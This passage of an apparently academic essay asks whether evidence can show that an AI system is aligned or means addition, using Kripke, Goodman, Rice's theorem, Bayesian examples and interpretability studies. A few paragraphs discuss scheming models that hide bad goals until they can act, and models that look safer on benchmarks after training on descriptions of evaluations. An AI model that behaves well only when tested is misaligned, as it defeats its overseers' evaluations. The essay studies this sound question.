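The tests therefore don't change the relative probability of these two hypotheses. But they eliminate any rival that predicted a different result, which makes the remaining hypotheses more probable. Suppose the engineers initially give A a probability of 1/2, Q₁ 1/4, Q₂ 1/8, and so on, halving it each time. They then test invoices of every size up to $10,000, and all the reports are correct. This rules out Q₁ to Q₉. Infinitely many rivals remain, but their combined initial probability was only 1/1,024, so the probability of A rises to 512/513, or about 99.8%.

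Other starting probabilities give a different result. If the engineers had given A a probability of one in a million and Q₁₀ a probability of 1/2, Q₁₀ would still be 500,000 times as probable as A after the same tests. Arvan's stronger claim therefore depends on how we spread probability over the functions before testing. We can't give every Qₙ an equal share, because infinitely many equal shares add up to more than one if each is positive and to zero if each is zero.

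Even where an equal spread is possible, there may be several ways to make it equal. The essay *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with the old problem of how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. The correct answer depends on how someone actually draws the chord, and for a neural network the process that matters is training.

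Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) make a related objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They are responding to an argument discussed by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, not to Arvan's. It holds that future AI systems may well become schemers, which only pretend to share their developers' aims, because so many different goals would lead a system to scheme. Belrose and Pope point out that similar counting would predict that neural networks almost never generalise. A network can fit its training examples and do almost anything on other inputs, but to generalise it has to compute a fairly specific function. Yet trained networks often generalise, so the number of functions of each kind is a poor guide to what training produces.

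One reply is that we should count parameter settings rather than functions, because training selects a setting and many settings compute the same function. For example, Agarwal notes that the d neurons in a network layer can be put in any of d! orders (d × (d − 1) × … × 1) without changing any output, as long as the next layer is adjusted to match. Counting settings may favour simple functions over those with arbitrary exceptions, which would be good news about Q₁₀. It is less clear that it favours an honest model over one that behaves well for strategic reasons.

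Arvan has a better case here, since he also argues that a model with bad goals would have a reason to hide them until it could act on them. A system has no comparable reason to switch to $5 above some particular amount, so we should take the possibility of a strategic liar more seriously than most functions that happen to fit the data. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) also reports that models trained on descriptions of safety evaluations refuse harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that familiarity with testing can make a model look safer. More tests of the same kind won't distinguish an honest model from one that behaves well only under test, so researchers need evidence that would probably differ between the two.

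Arvan's own remedy also depends on using evidence to predict behaviour. He proposes that we control AI systems as we do people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. To rely on deterrence, we have to expect a system that has responded to incentives so far to keep responding to them. But infinitely many functions fit its past responses, including some on which it stops responding next year. If the evidence can still support our expectation, the existence of these other functions alone can't prevent evidence from supporting the claim that a system is aligned.

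### Ordinary induction

Arvan's problem resembles the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". *Counterfactuals and Grue* states the riddle using emeralds. Every emerald anyone has observed is green, but it is also *grue*, which means either green and observed or blue and unobserved. We take our observations to support the claim that all emeralds are green, and not that all are grue, but it is hard to explain why we are entitled to. Few people conclude that we have no idea what colour the next emerald will be. If the mere existence of rival hypotheses ruled out knowledge, we would know nothing about unobserved emeralds, or about whether a bridge will hold tomorrow.

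One popular answer is that an observed emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but wouldn't have been grue. Engineers can sometimes establish something similar about a machine. If the invoice program has no access to a clock and the invoices carry no dates or other clues to the time, its reports can't depend on the date. This one fact about its construction rules out infinitely many date-limited functions. So evidence about how a system works can do more than add another case to a sample, although it will be harder to obtain for a large model that can infer the date from what it reads.

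Engineers can also use statistics to draw a limited conclusion without assigning probabilities to individual functions. If they draw 3,000 invoices at random from those the system will handle, and every report is correct, they can be 95% confident that the system makes mistakes on fewer than one in 1,000 such invoices. The calculation assumes that the mix of invoices stays the same. If all the company's invoices were under $10,000 during the test, the result provides no evidence about how the system will handle the one for $12,400.

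All these methods help engineers predict what the system will do. The argument from primitive meaning would still apply even if they could already predict everything it will do. If they had a list of the system's reports for every possible invoice, they would have a full answer to Arvan's question about which function the system computes, but premise 2 would still imply that the list doesn't make it true that the system means the sum.

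### Rice's theorem

Some computer scientists make a different argument for limits on verification, based on a theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953. According to Rice's theorem, if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

Always reporting the sum of an invoice's lines is a property of this kind. No algorithm can detect it in every program, because such an algorithm could be used to determine whether any program stops on any input, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that. Given any program M and input i, we can write a new program that runs M on i, ignores the result, and then adds up the lines of whatever invoice it receives and reports the sum. The new program always reports the sum if M stops on i, and never reports anything if M runs forever.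 Checking whether the new program has the property would therefore show whether M stops on i.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method for verifying all programs, but we can still verify particular ones. For example, a programmer can easily prove that a few lines of code add up a list correctly. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, point out that many neural networks always finish their calculation and accept inputs of a fixed size. An input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values, so one could in principle check them all. This is impractical, since even 300 bits allow more inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. They recommend building systems from components with proven properties instead of verifying arbitrary systems afterwards. They also warn that running a network repeatedly in a loop,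 as AI agents do, can remove the guarantee that it will stop, unless something forces it to.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this covers only one fixed system at a time. No algorithm can certify safety across all finite systems, or decide in general whether a safe system will stay safe after it next modifies itself. This seriously limits what can be verified about a system that freely rewrites its own code, but its developers could allow only modifications that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita would regard that restriction as giving up some of the system's generality. Großmann, who thinks general alignment is unsolvable, accepts that such results concern the worst case and don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

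Like Arvan's argument, Rice's theorem concerns the function a system computes, but the difficulty remains even when there is no shortage of data. Engineers may have the whole program, which determines the function it computes, and still lack a general method for working out what that function is. According to the argument from primitive meaning, even unlimited data and the ability to work out everything that followed from them wouldn't help.

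Agarwal combines several limits into one result, that no procedure can be *sound* (it never certifies a misaligned system), *general* (it certifies every aligned system and covers all inputs) and *tractable* (it finishes in a reasonable time), although any two are possible together. Part of the proof relies on Rice's theorem and related results, and another part on the fact that a finite sample can't cover infinitely many inputs. Agarwal also claims that two networks can give the same outputs for every input and still differ in alignment, because they have different internal goals and would behave differently in new conditions.

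The evidence for this last claim is weaker than the claim requires. One of Agarwal's examples is a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, and the system learned to reach the end instead of the coin. That system behaves like a coin-seeking one only until someone moves the coin. Two networks that agree on every input will also behave the same way in new conditions. If one is aligned and the other isn't, the difference must lie in something other than their behaviour, such as their internal organisation or a primitive fact about what each of them means.

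## How a primitive fact could still leave evidence

A primitive fact can be easy to detect. Physicists don't explain an electron's charge by anything more basic, but they can measure it by watching how electrons move between electrified plates. The charge doesn't consist in this movement, and some other force could in principle push an uncharged particle along the same path. Physicists can infer the charge from the movement because they know the laws that connect the two.

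Primitivists can allow that something observable gives us a reason to believe that the invoice system means the sum by "total", as long as there is a *linking principle*, a law or general truth that connects meaning facts with observable facts. The argument that nobody could ever verify what an AI system means does not allow for this possibility.

### Ninety per cent and thirty per cent

An observation is evidence that a system means addition if systems that mean addition are more likely to show it than systems that don't. Here is an example with invented figures. Engineers think it as likely as not that a system means addition by "+". They look for a certain feature, which might be a pattern in how the system corrects itself or an arrangement of its internal parts. The feature occurs in 90% of systems that mean addition and in 30% of systems that don't. If M is the hypothesis that the system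 means addition and F is the finding that it has the feature, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(M | F) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

Out of 200 such systems, 100 mean addition and 120 have the feature. Of those 120, 90 mean addition, so finding the feature raises the probability that a system means addition from 50% to 75%. Of the 80 systems without the feature, 10 mean addition, so looking for the feature and not finding it lowers the probability to 12.5%. The feature can be evidence of what a system means without explaining it or guaranteeing it, since 30 of the 120 systems that have the feature don't mean addition.

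If what a system means is unconnected to its other features, the two rates are equal. Suppose both are 60%. The calculation then gives 0.30 / 0.60, so the probability stays at 50%, however many such features the engineers check. The systems that mean addition might happen to share a feature that the others lack, but nobody would have reason to expect this or to rely on it when judging the next system.

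The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who thinks that only conscious beings can mean anything, and that the system almost certainly isn't conscious, might start at 1%. The same finding, with the rates of 90% and 30%, would raise that to only about 3%.

A primitivist who wants to allow evidence therefore needs a reason to expect the two rates to differ.

### Why Jones is ready to say "125"

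One possible reason is that meaning explains behaviour. In an example from Boghossian, someone applies the word "dog" to a beagle, and not to a cat or a tree, partly because of what she means by it. A disposition could explain this too, just as a person's aversion to risk can explain why he turned down an investment. But Boghossian thinks that meaning also explains the disposition. Suppose that Jones looks at 68 + 57 and is ready to say "125", but keeps quiet. He was ready to say it partly because he means addition by "+". Nothing can explain itself, so Boghossian concludes that meaning addition isn't the same as having the disposition.

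Boghossian directs this argument at everyone who identifies meaning with a disposition, including those who regard the identity as a scientific discovery. If water is H2O, then whatever we can explain by saying that something is water can also be explained by saying that it is H2O. Likewise, a description of Jones's dispositions should be able to replace "he means addition" in our explanations, and Boghossian thinks it can't. A defender of dispositions can reply that one disposition may explain another. A glass is disposed to break if tapped in one particular spot because it is fragile in general, and Jones may be ready to say "125" because he has a general disposition to give sums.

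Both sides agree that what Jones means helps explain why he is ready to say "125". We can often infer a cause from what it explains, as a doctor infers an infection from a fever. So a bystander could learn what Jones means from how he is disposed to answer, even if the meaning is primitive, though Boghossian doesn't draw this conclusion himself.

The strength of this evidence depends on which other meanings could explain the same dispositions. Miller, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein and Kripke's Causal-Historical Picture of Reference*, points out that if Jones meant subtraction by "+", he would answer 11 to "68 + 57", and if he meant multiplication he would answer 3,876. A few of Jones's actual answers make both hypotheses very improbable, provided that people mostly give answers that are correct for what they mean. This assumption is a modest linking principle, and without it Jones could mean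 multiplication but add by mistake every time.

Miller uses the name *skaddition* for a quus-like function that differs from addition only at numbers too large for Jones to grasp. Jones's dispositions fit both meanings equally well, so none of his answers counts against skaddition, and a bystander has to rely on how probable each meaning was to begin with.

Simplicity may help the bystander here, although it couldn't supply the fact that the sceptic demanded of Jones. If primitivists are right, that fact already exists, and she only needs a reason to favour one hypothesis about it. David Lewis gave one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas a quus-like function requires a change, and nothing in Jones amounts to an intention to change. Lewis offered this as part of a theory of what meaning is, but a primitivist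 can treat it as a claim about what people are likely to mean. The claim is plausible because it is hard to see how Jones could have come to mean a function that changes at a point he will never reach, though if meaning is primitive, we can't assume that there must be an account of how he came to mean it.

Boghossian himself has raised a doubt about whether a primitive meaning can guide anyone. In a 2012 paper that the encyclopedia discusses, he argues that to follow a rule, Jones would have to infer what it requires in each case. But inferring is also a way of following a rule, so he would first need another inference, and so on without end. Miller has replied that someone with the right training applies a rule directly, without any inference. If Miller is right, the fact that Jones means addition can explain why he answers "125" without this regress.

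The worry that Jones's brain leaves no causal role for meaning is harder to answer. Child sets out an argument of this kind. If you say "Turn right" and I turn right, the meaning of your words seems to be part of the cause. But suppose that everything that happens also has a complete cause that doesn't involve meaning, and that my turn didn't have two separate causes, each sufficient by itself. Then meaning supervenes on non-semantic facts. Child believes in supervenience but doesn't rest his case on this argument, because opponents can deny that everything has a complete non-semantic cause.

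Supervenient primitivists can welcome the conclusion. It is harder for lawful primitivists, because they think meaning is something over and above the physical facts. If they admit that Jones's neurons are enough to explain his readiness to say "125", they can't also treat that readiness as an effect of what he means. They can say instead that the organisation of his brain produces the readiness and, by a law of nature, also gives rise to the meaning. The readiness would then be evidence of the meaning without being its effect, just as thunder is evidence of a flash of lightning because a single electrical discharge produces both. On this view, Jones's dispositions are evidence of what he means only if there is such a law.

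### Laws like those for consciousness

Some philosophers believe in laws of this kind for consciousness. David Chalmers argues in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* that the complete physical truth about our world doesn't guarantee the truths about conscious experience. But he thinks that laws of nature in our world connect physical states with experiences, so brain activity can be evidence of consciousness. Researchers look for these connections by scanning people's brains while those people report what they see. They study people whom everyone already takes to be conscious, and they assume that the reports are mostly accurate.

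A lawful primitivist could look for linking principles about meaning in a similar way. One might be that any system with a certain organisation means addition by whichever sign plays a certain role in it. Another might be that anyone who uses "+" in certain ways, and corrects certain mistakes, probably means addition. A principle about internal organisation alone won't work for every word. A model trained on English* would have the same organisation as one trained on English, so the principle for "cat" would have to mention a system's history or surroundings.

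Philosophers have generally found consciousness more puzzling than meaning. Boghossian quotes Chalmers's remark that problems about the content of our thoughts are "puzzles rather than mysteries", and replies that we underestimate how mysterious they are. But in one respect meaning seems easier to detect than consciousness. Gasparri, who defends supervenience, imagines a world like ours except that "red" means blue and "blue" means red. In each world, someone shows Rebecca a blue mug and asks her to write down its colour. She writes "blue" in our world and "red" in the other, so the marks on the paper are different. By contrast, many philosophers think that two people's colour experiences could be swapped without any difference in what they say or do.

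The example assumes that Rebecca's answers express what she means. Someone who believes that meaning is independent of use can describe a case in which Rebecca means red by "blue" and writes "blue" for the mug by mistake. And no case like the mug would show whether Jones means addition or skaddition, because Jones can't grasp the numbers for which they differ.

Hattiangadi (2024), in *Quadders and Zombies*, argues that physical duplicates can differ in what they mean. The argument draws on Kripke's case against identifying the mind with the body, and it depends on two kinds of possible being, both exact physical copies of us. *Quadders* mean a quus-like function by "plus", while the thoughts and words of *zombies* aren't about anything. If such beings are possible, intentionality (the meaning of words and the content of thoughts) doesn't supervene on the physical.

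The possibility of quadders is no reason to suspect the new accountant of being one, since what is possible may still be very improbable. Likewise, people who think there could be an unconscious duplicate of their neighbour don't usually suspect their neighbour of being unconscious. A lawful primitivist can say that quadders and zombies exist only in worlds with different laws.

Quadders do make it harder to see how anyone could discover the law itself. A quadder would use the word "addition" for her own function, so researchers could find out only which kind of brain goes with *saying* "I mean addition". To conclude that it goes with meaning addition, they would have to assume that their subjects use these words with the same meaning as the researchers. Each of us can avoid this assumption only in our own case.

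Sultanescu (2024), in *How Not to Brush Questions under the Rug*, argues that meaning can be irreducible and still have a nature that philosophers can study. This argument opposes primitivists who might refuse to look for linking principles because they think we use meaning to explain other things and can't investigate meaning itself. Child, for example, points out that a community whose members don't regularly agree on their answers isn't multiplying. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they are multiplying, because people who meant a quus-like counterpart of multiplication would normally agree too.

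### Hearing what someone means

McDowell thinks we usually know what other people mean without inferring it. If he is right, we don't need a law to infer it with. He developed the general idea in his 1982 paper "Criteria, Defeasibility, and Knowledge", on how we know other people's minds. *McDowell and scepticism about other minds* explains that some followers of Wittgenstein had given up on proving by induction from behaviour that other people have minds, and instead proposed a logical connection between behaviour and mind. On their view, anyone who understands the word "pain" knows that, all else being equal, someone who winces and groans is in pain. Such behaviour is a "criterion" of pain but not a guarantee, since people can pretend.

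McDowell objected that this doesn't give us knowledge. If all I have to go on is that you are wincing, and you could be wincing without being in pain, then for all I know you aren't in pain. He proposed instead that when you are in pain and show it, I can literally see that you are in pain, whereas when you pretend, I only seem to see it. I may not notice any difference, but it doesn't follow that I am aware of the same thing in both cases.

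McDowell takes a similar view of how we hear what a speaker is saying. Child agrees, and points out that this is a claim about how we know what people mean, not about what meaning is, so it is compatible with supervenience. It is also compatible with meaning facts being primitive. If they are primitive and McDowell is right, people routinely know primitive facts about what others mean.

*Criteria for indefeasible knowledge* argues that McDowell's premises are inconsistent. He wants to block a sceptical argument that starts from the claim that we can't distinguish a genuine experience from a deceptive one. He accepts that claim, but if seeing your pain shows me that you aren't pretending, it seems I can distinguish the two. McDowell could answer that an ability doesn't have to be infallible. I can see that you are in pain when you are, even though you would have fooled me if you had been pretending.

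This answer is reasonable for people, but it doesn't help the company much. When its engineers read the invoice system's explanation of what a total is, they may perceive what the system means or only seem to, and they can't find out which by reading it again.

Perceptual abilities also work only in suitable surroundings. A shopper who can recognise a lemon by sight can't rely on this in a shop that also sells wax lemons, even if the one she picks up is real. We learned to hear meaning among people, whose fluent speech nearly always means something to them. To rely on the same ability with a chatbot, we would need some idea of how often fluent machines mean what they seem to mean. The calculation needed the same kind of rate, so even direct recognition of meaning in machines requires a linking principle.

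### From the accountant to the invoice system

The oldest answer to the problem of other minds is an argument from analogy. I know in my own case that certain thoughts go with certain behaviour. Other people behave as I do and have bodies like mine, so they probably have thoughts too. Critics object that this generalises from a single case. The objection is weaker when the similarities are as extensive as they are between people. The new accountant has the same kind of brain as her employer, learned to count in much the same way and shares his distant ancestors, so it would be very surprising if he meant something by "total" and she didn't.

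The invoice system resembles the employer in its sums and its English, but in little else. Boghossian thinks that creatures with minds very unlike ours could mean addition, which is a reason not to require too much similarity. But studying people won't show us which similarities matter, because in people they occur together. The human beings we know to mean addition all have neurons, had a childhood, are conscious and have had other people correct their mistakes. Brain injuries can separate some abilities, as when a patient can still hold a conversation but can no longer do sums. These cases help to show which parts of the brain are needed for arithmetic, but no patient has lost all her neurons and kept the same organisation in some other material. The evidence from people therefore fits a law that covers only living brains, which would exclude the invoice system, as well as it fits a law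 that covers any system with the right organisation, which could include it.

Kripke's sceptical solution avoids the problem. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it entitles us to say that someone means green by "green" if we observe in enough cases that her use agrees with ours. On this view, the agreement isn't evidence of any further fact. If agreement were all that mattered, the company could already say that its system means the sum. A primitivist, however, can treat agreement only as a sign of what someone means, and not a very selective one, because a pocket calculator also agrees with us about sums.

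Another argument for other people's minds is that they best explain what people do. Nothing else explains nearly as well why the accountant rechecks an odd-looking invoice and then asks whether a line is missing. If the invoice system does the same, there is a competing explanation: its developers trained it on a vast amount of text by people who meant something by their words, so it would produce similar sentences whether or not it meant anything itself. This kind of training brings the second rate in the calculation closer to the first. Suppose 90% of systems that mean addition can explain what a sum is, but training has given the same ability to 85% of systems that don't. Finding the ability then raises the probability from 50% to only about 51%. A feature that training didn't aim at can be better evidence, because there is less reason to expect it in a system that means nothing. This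 is one reason to look inside models as well as at their answers.

A feature can be strong evidence that a system means addition without making every alternative less likely. A system that doesn't mean addition may mean something quus-like or nothing. Suppose that each of these possibilities starts at 25%, and that the feature never occurs in systems that mean something quus-like but occurs in 60% of systems that mean nothing. Systems that don't mean addition then have the feature 30% of the time, as in the first example, so finding it again raises the probability of addition from 50% to 75%. But the probability that the system means nothing is still 25%, because the whole gain comes from ruling out the quus-like meanings. This hardly matters for the accountant, since nobody seriously thinks that she means nothing, but the possibility that the invoice system means nothing may be the main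 alternative to addition.

### Rates that nobody has measured

All these percentages are invented, and it isn't clear how anyone could replace them with real ones. Doctors evaluate a new test for a disease by trying it on some patients they already know have the disease and some they know don't, perhaps from a more reliable test such as a biopsy. To evaluate a test for meaning addition, engineers would need some AI systems that they already knew meant addition and some that they knew didn't. No such collection exists, and engineers can't use the new test to assemble one because they don't yet know what its results indicate.

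Researchers could write a program that provably adds and train other systems to compute quus-like functions. Since they would know which function each system computes, they could count how often a feature occurs in each kind. This would measure how well the feature identifies the function a system computes, but it would leave open the original question of whether a system that computes addition also means addition.

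Statisticians can sometimes estimate how accurate several medical tests are without knowing who is ill, by comparing how often the tests agree in different groups of patients and assuming that their errors are independent. Engineers might try this with several proposed signs that an AI system means addition. Close agreement would suggest that the signs were all detecting the same thing, but it wouldn't show whether that thing was meaning addition or the ability to add reliably.

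The rates therefore have to come from a view about which linking principle is true. Being unsure about this weakens the evidence but doesn't destroy it. Suppose the engineers consider two views equally likely. On the first, the feature is connected with meaning, and 90% of systems that mean addition have it, compared with 30% of those that don't. On the second, the feature is irrelevant, and 60% of systems have it whatever they mean. If the system is as likely as not to mean addition, it has a 60% chance of having the feature on either view, so finding the feature doesn't favour one view over the other. The probability that the system means addition becomes the average of 75% and 50%, which is 62.5%. It would stay at 50% only if the engineers were certain that the feature is irrelevant, and primitivism alone doesn't justify that certainty.

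But there is no way to check the engineers' view that the two possibilities are equally likely. Suppose one engineer thinks meaning depends only on organisation and another thinks it requires a living brain. They could examine the same thousand systems, agree about every feature of each, and still disagree as much as they did at the start. By contrast, doctors who start with different opinions about a test usually come to agree as they see its results for patients whose diagnosis they can confirm.

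## What tests, internal measurements and self-reports show about a model's grasp of a rule

Evidence about what an AI system means has to come from what it does, what happens inside it, or what it reports about itself. Researchers have studied all three in language models, often using arithmetic because nobody disputes the right answers. Primitivists need a linking principle before they can treat any of this as evidence of meaning. But even without knowing which principle is true, we can ask which accounts of a system's meaning become less likely given the results.

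### Adding longer numbers

Kripke's Jones had never added a number above 56. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) put six language models in a similar position by training them on sums of numbers up to a certain length and then testing them on longer numbers. The rule for addition is the same for any number of digits, so a model that has learned it should be able to add the longer numbers too.

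The models ranged in size from GPT-2 small, with about 124 million parameters, to Lucie-7B, with 7 billion. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. Each cell in the last two columns of the table gives the percentage of correct answers for numbers within the training range, then for numbers one or two digits longer, then for numbers three or four digits longer.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Ordinary training | With help representing numbers |
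|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2 / 0 / 0 | 99.5 / 58.3 / 1.4 |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 59.0 / 1.5 |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7 / 15.9 / 0 | 99.3 / 59.3 / 1.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1 / 0 / 0 | 98.5 / 73.4 / 10.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4 / 0.1 / 0 | 97.7 / 26.7 / 0.1 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6 / 13.6 / 2.3 | 99.1 / 33.6 / 8.2 |

With ordinary training, three of the models hadn't fully learned to add even within their range, so it's no surprise that they failed outside it. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the other three, answered 94.4% of sums correctly at up to 15 digits and almost none at 16 or 17.

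Barman and colleagues helped the models in two ways. For the three smallest, they fed in each number as a single unit and built a separate component to write the answer, starting from the last digit. For the others, they kept the ordinary text and added information about the numbers to it. In a further experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, they marked which column each digit belonged to. This gave the best result for the longest numbers, 34.2% correct, compared with 91.8% within the model's training range.

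They tried six remedies, some of them on the simpler task of deciding whether every number in a sequence is positive. Stating the procedure in the prompt helped the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on short and medium sequences, but its accuracy still collapsed on long ones. Training small networks to write out each intermediate step delayed the collapse to longer sequences but did not prevent it.

Another experiment tested whether ten models could find a general rule and then apply it. In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to express her income as a formula, (a − b − c) × d, and then use its own formula to solve a problem with the same structure about a laboratory that makes ceramic parts. Over 214 such pairs of problems, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6% and 90.2% when they solved the second problem directly, but 86.9%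 and 72.0% when they had to use their own formulas.

Larger numbers made the second step, applying the formula, much harder. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 of the problems. It applied 181 of these correctly to the ordinary quantities, but only 90 when the largest quantity in each problem had 13 digits. So a model can state a rule in general form and still often fail to follow it.

### A slip or a different rule?

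A tired bookkeeper will make mistakes when adding long columns, but nobody concludes that she means something other than addition. Barman and colleagues accept that limits of memory and precision could cause errors in a model too. But they would expect such limits to reduce accuracy gradually, so they take a sudden collapse to show that the model hasn't learned the rule.

We can make this comparison more precise. Suppose a system follows the right procedure but has a small probability s of slipping in each column, regardless of what happens in the others. The probability that it gets all n columns right is then:

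P(correct) = (1 − s)ⁿ

In one experiment, Barman and colleagues gave the models a written procedure for addition and asked them to apply it to numbers of different lengths. Qwen3-32B got 90% of the five-digit sums right. If its errors were all slips, it should get about 48% (0.9⁷) of the 35-digit sums right, since these have seven times as many columns. It got 39%, which is fairly close. The same calculation predicts that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct would fall from 82% to about 25%, but it got none of the 35-digit sums right. If Llama-3.2-1B had only been making slips in the earlier experiment, its accuracy would have stayed near 90% for one or two extra digits, but it dropped to 0.1%.

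Qwen3-32B's scores therefore look like a tired bookkeeper's, but its working doesn't. At each step, the procedure removes the last digit of each number, adds these digits to any carry, puts the resulting digit at the front of the answer and passes on the new carry. The model almost always removed the right digits. But it wrote the correct carry only 49.4% of the time, about as often as it would have by always writing the same one, and the correct new digit only 14.2% of the time. For 55900 + 40560, it recorded steps that lead to 100000 and then gave the correct sum, 96460. Only 24 of its 90 correct answers to five-digit sums came with correct steps. A mistake in a bookkeeper's working normally makes her total wrong, so the model must usually have reached its totals in some other way.

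The collapse has at least three possible explanations. The model may have learned a quus-like function, it may have learned addition but be unable to handle long numbers, or it may have no settled way of continuing beyond its training range. Marking the columns raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from zero to 72.9% for numbers one or two digits beyond that range, which suggests that the model failed partly because it lost track of which digits belong together. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test both whether a model can represent them and whether it can apply the rule, and that their measurements don't fully separate the two.

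A low score alone doesn't show that a model follows a quus-like rule. Better evidence would be wrong answers that follow a consistent pattern, as Jones's would if he answered 5 to every sum involving large numbers.

For a primitivist, no pattern of errors strictly rules out that a system means addition, because Smith can mean addition and still regularly forget to carry. But if systems mostly give answers that are correct for what they mean, a sudden drop to 0.1% accuracy is evidence that the system doesn't mean addition. A model that means nothing by "+" could fail in the same way, so the drop isn't necessarily evidence that the system means some other function.

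These results are also little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, because Barman and colleagues tested none of them. They switched off the mode in which the Qwen3 models reason at length before answering, and they accept that tools might extend a model's range. A model that can write and run a short program can add numbers far longer than any in these tests. The program does the adding, but if the model chooses the right program and gives it the right numbers, that is still some evidence that it has grasped what the instruction requires.

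### How one model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can study how a model calculates, an approach called *mechanistic interpretability*, instead of testing it on ever longer numbers. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They looked for *features*, patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9, and worked out which features influenced which others. They did this by replacing parts of the model with a more readable substitute trained to imitate those parts, so their account is approximate.

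Researchers found that the model adds the numbers along two parallel paths. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other works out the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The model then combines the results to get 95, the only number from 88 to 96 that ends in 5.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in texts with no plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped predict the minute at which an observation would end. In a list of academic references, it helped predict the year of publication from a journal's volume number. One reference was to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

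The same component contributes to addition in very different settings, and changing it changes the answer as expected. This counts against the idea that the model has just memorised the answers to written sums. The model's method differs from the one taught in schools, but that doesn't matter to a primitivist, because someone can mean addition whether she uses her fingers, an abacus or columns on paper.

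How far the method extends does matter. The rough estimate has to be within about 4 of the true sum for the last digit to settle the answer. This is easy for two-digit numbers, but for twelve-digit numbers the estimate would have to be correct almost to the last digit, so a rough one wouldn't be enough. A model with only these two paths would fail on long sums. Claude 3.5 Haiku may have other ways of handling them, which a study of two-digit sums wouldn't reveal.

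Information can also be present inside a model without enabling it to add. Barman and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity, to identify the last digit of the sum in Llama-3.2-1B. After the model's ordinary training, the probe was right 12.7% of the time, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. After training with the extra number information, the probe was right 84.8% of the time, but the model still failed to add long numbers.

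### Two explanations for the same neurons

The account of 36 + 59 would be stronger evidence if no other account fitted the model's internal activity. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such explanations are unique, using networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate. One network computes *exclusive or* (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

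A simplified example helps to explain the problem. Suppose neuron A counts how many inputs are 1, neuron B counts how many are 0, and the rest of the network outputs whichever count is smaller:

| Inputs | Neuron A | Neuron B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

To explain this as logic, we have to decide which levels of activity count as "yes". If we choose 1 and above, a "yes" from neuron A means that at least one input is 1, a "yes" from neuron B means that at least one input is 0, and the network outputs 1 when both are "yes". If we count only 2 as "yes", a "yes" from neuron A means that both inputs are 1, a "yes" from neuron B means that both are 0, and the network outputs 1 when neither is "yes". Both explanations are right for all four pairs of inputs, though they describe different steps.

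An experiment can distinguish the two explanations. The experimenter gives the network the inputs 0 and 1 but forces neuron A to 2, the value it would have if both inputs were 1. Neuron B is still at 1, so the network outputs 1. The first explanation predicts this output because both answers are yes, while the second predicts 0 because neuron A's answer is now yes. This kind of experiment, called an *interchange intervention*, is a much stricter test than watching the network run normally.

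But interventions don't always leave a single explanation. The XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied had two layers of three neurons between its inputs and output. They found 85 parts of the network that could compute XOR without the rest. They then listed every way of reading the neurons in each part as logical operations that fitted their activity, an average of about 536 per part. Finally, they used interchange interventions to search for neurons that matched the steps of two different procedures for computing XOR. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

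When Méloux and colleagues widened a network's layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models do a huge number of tasks, so they may have fewer rival explanations than their size suggests. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models could differ from their small ones, but they think anyone who says the problem disappears should show why.

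In all these explanations the network computes XOR, but by different methods. XOR has only four possible pairs of inputs, so the difference doesn't affect what the network will do. It matters more for the invoice system, because two accounts of its method could predict the same output for every invoice in the tests but different outputs for larger invoices. Arvan's problem of rival functions can therefore return as a problem of rival explanations of the system's internals, although engineers can use interventions to rule out some of these explanations.

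### How much can a translation add?

To compare a network with a procedure, researchers translate the network's internal states into the procedure's steps. They often allow only *linear* translations, which can rotate the space of internal states but can't bend it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be as complicated as we like, any procedure can be matched to any network that meets a few conditions. These include that the network solves the task and that its internal states preserve all the information in the input.

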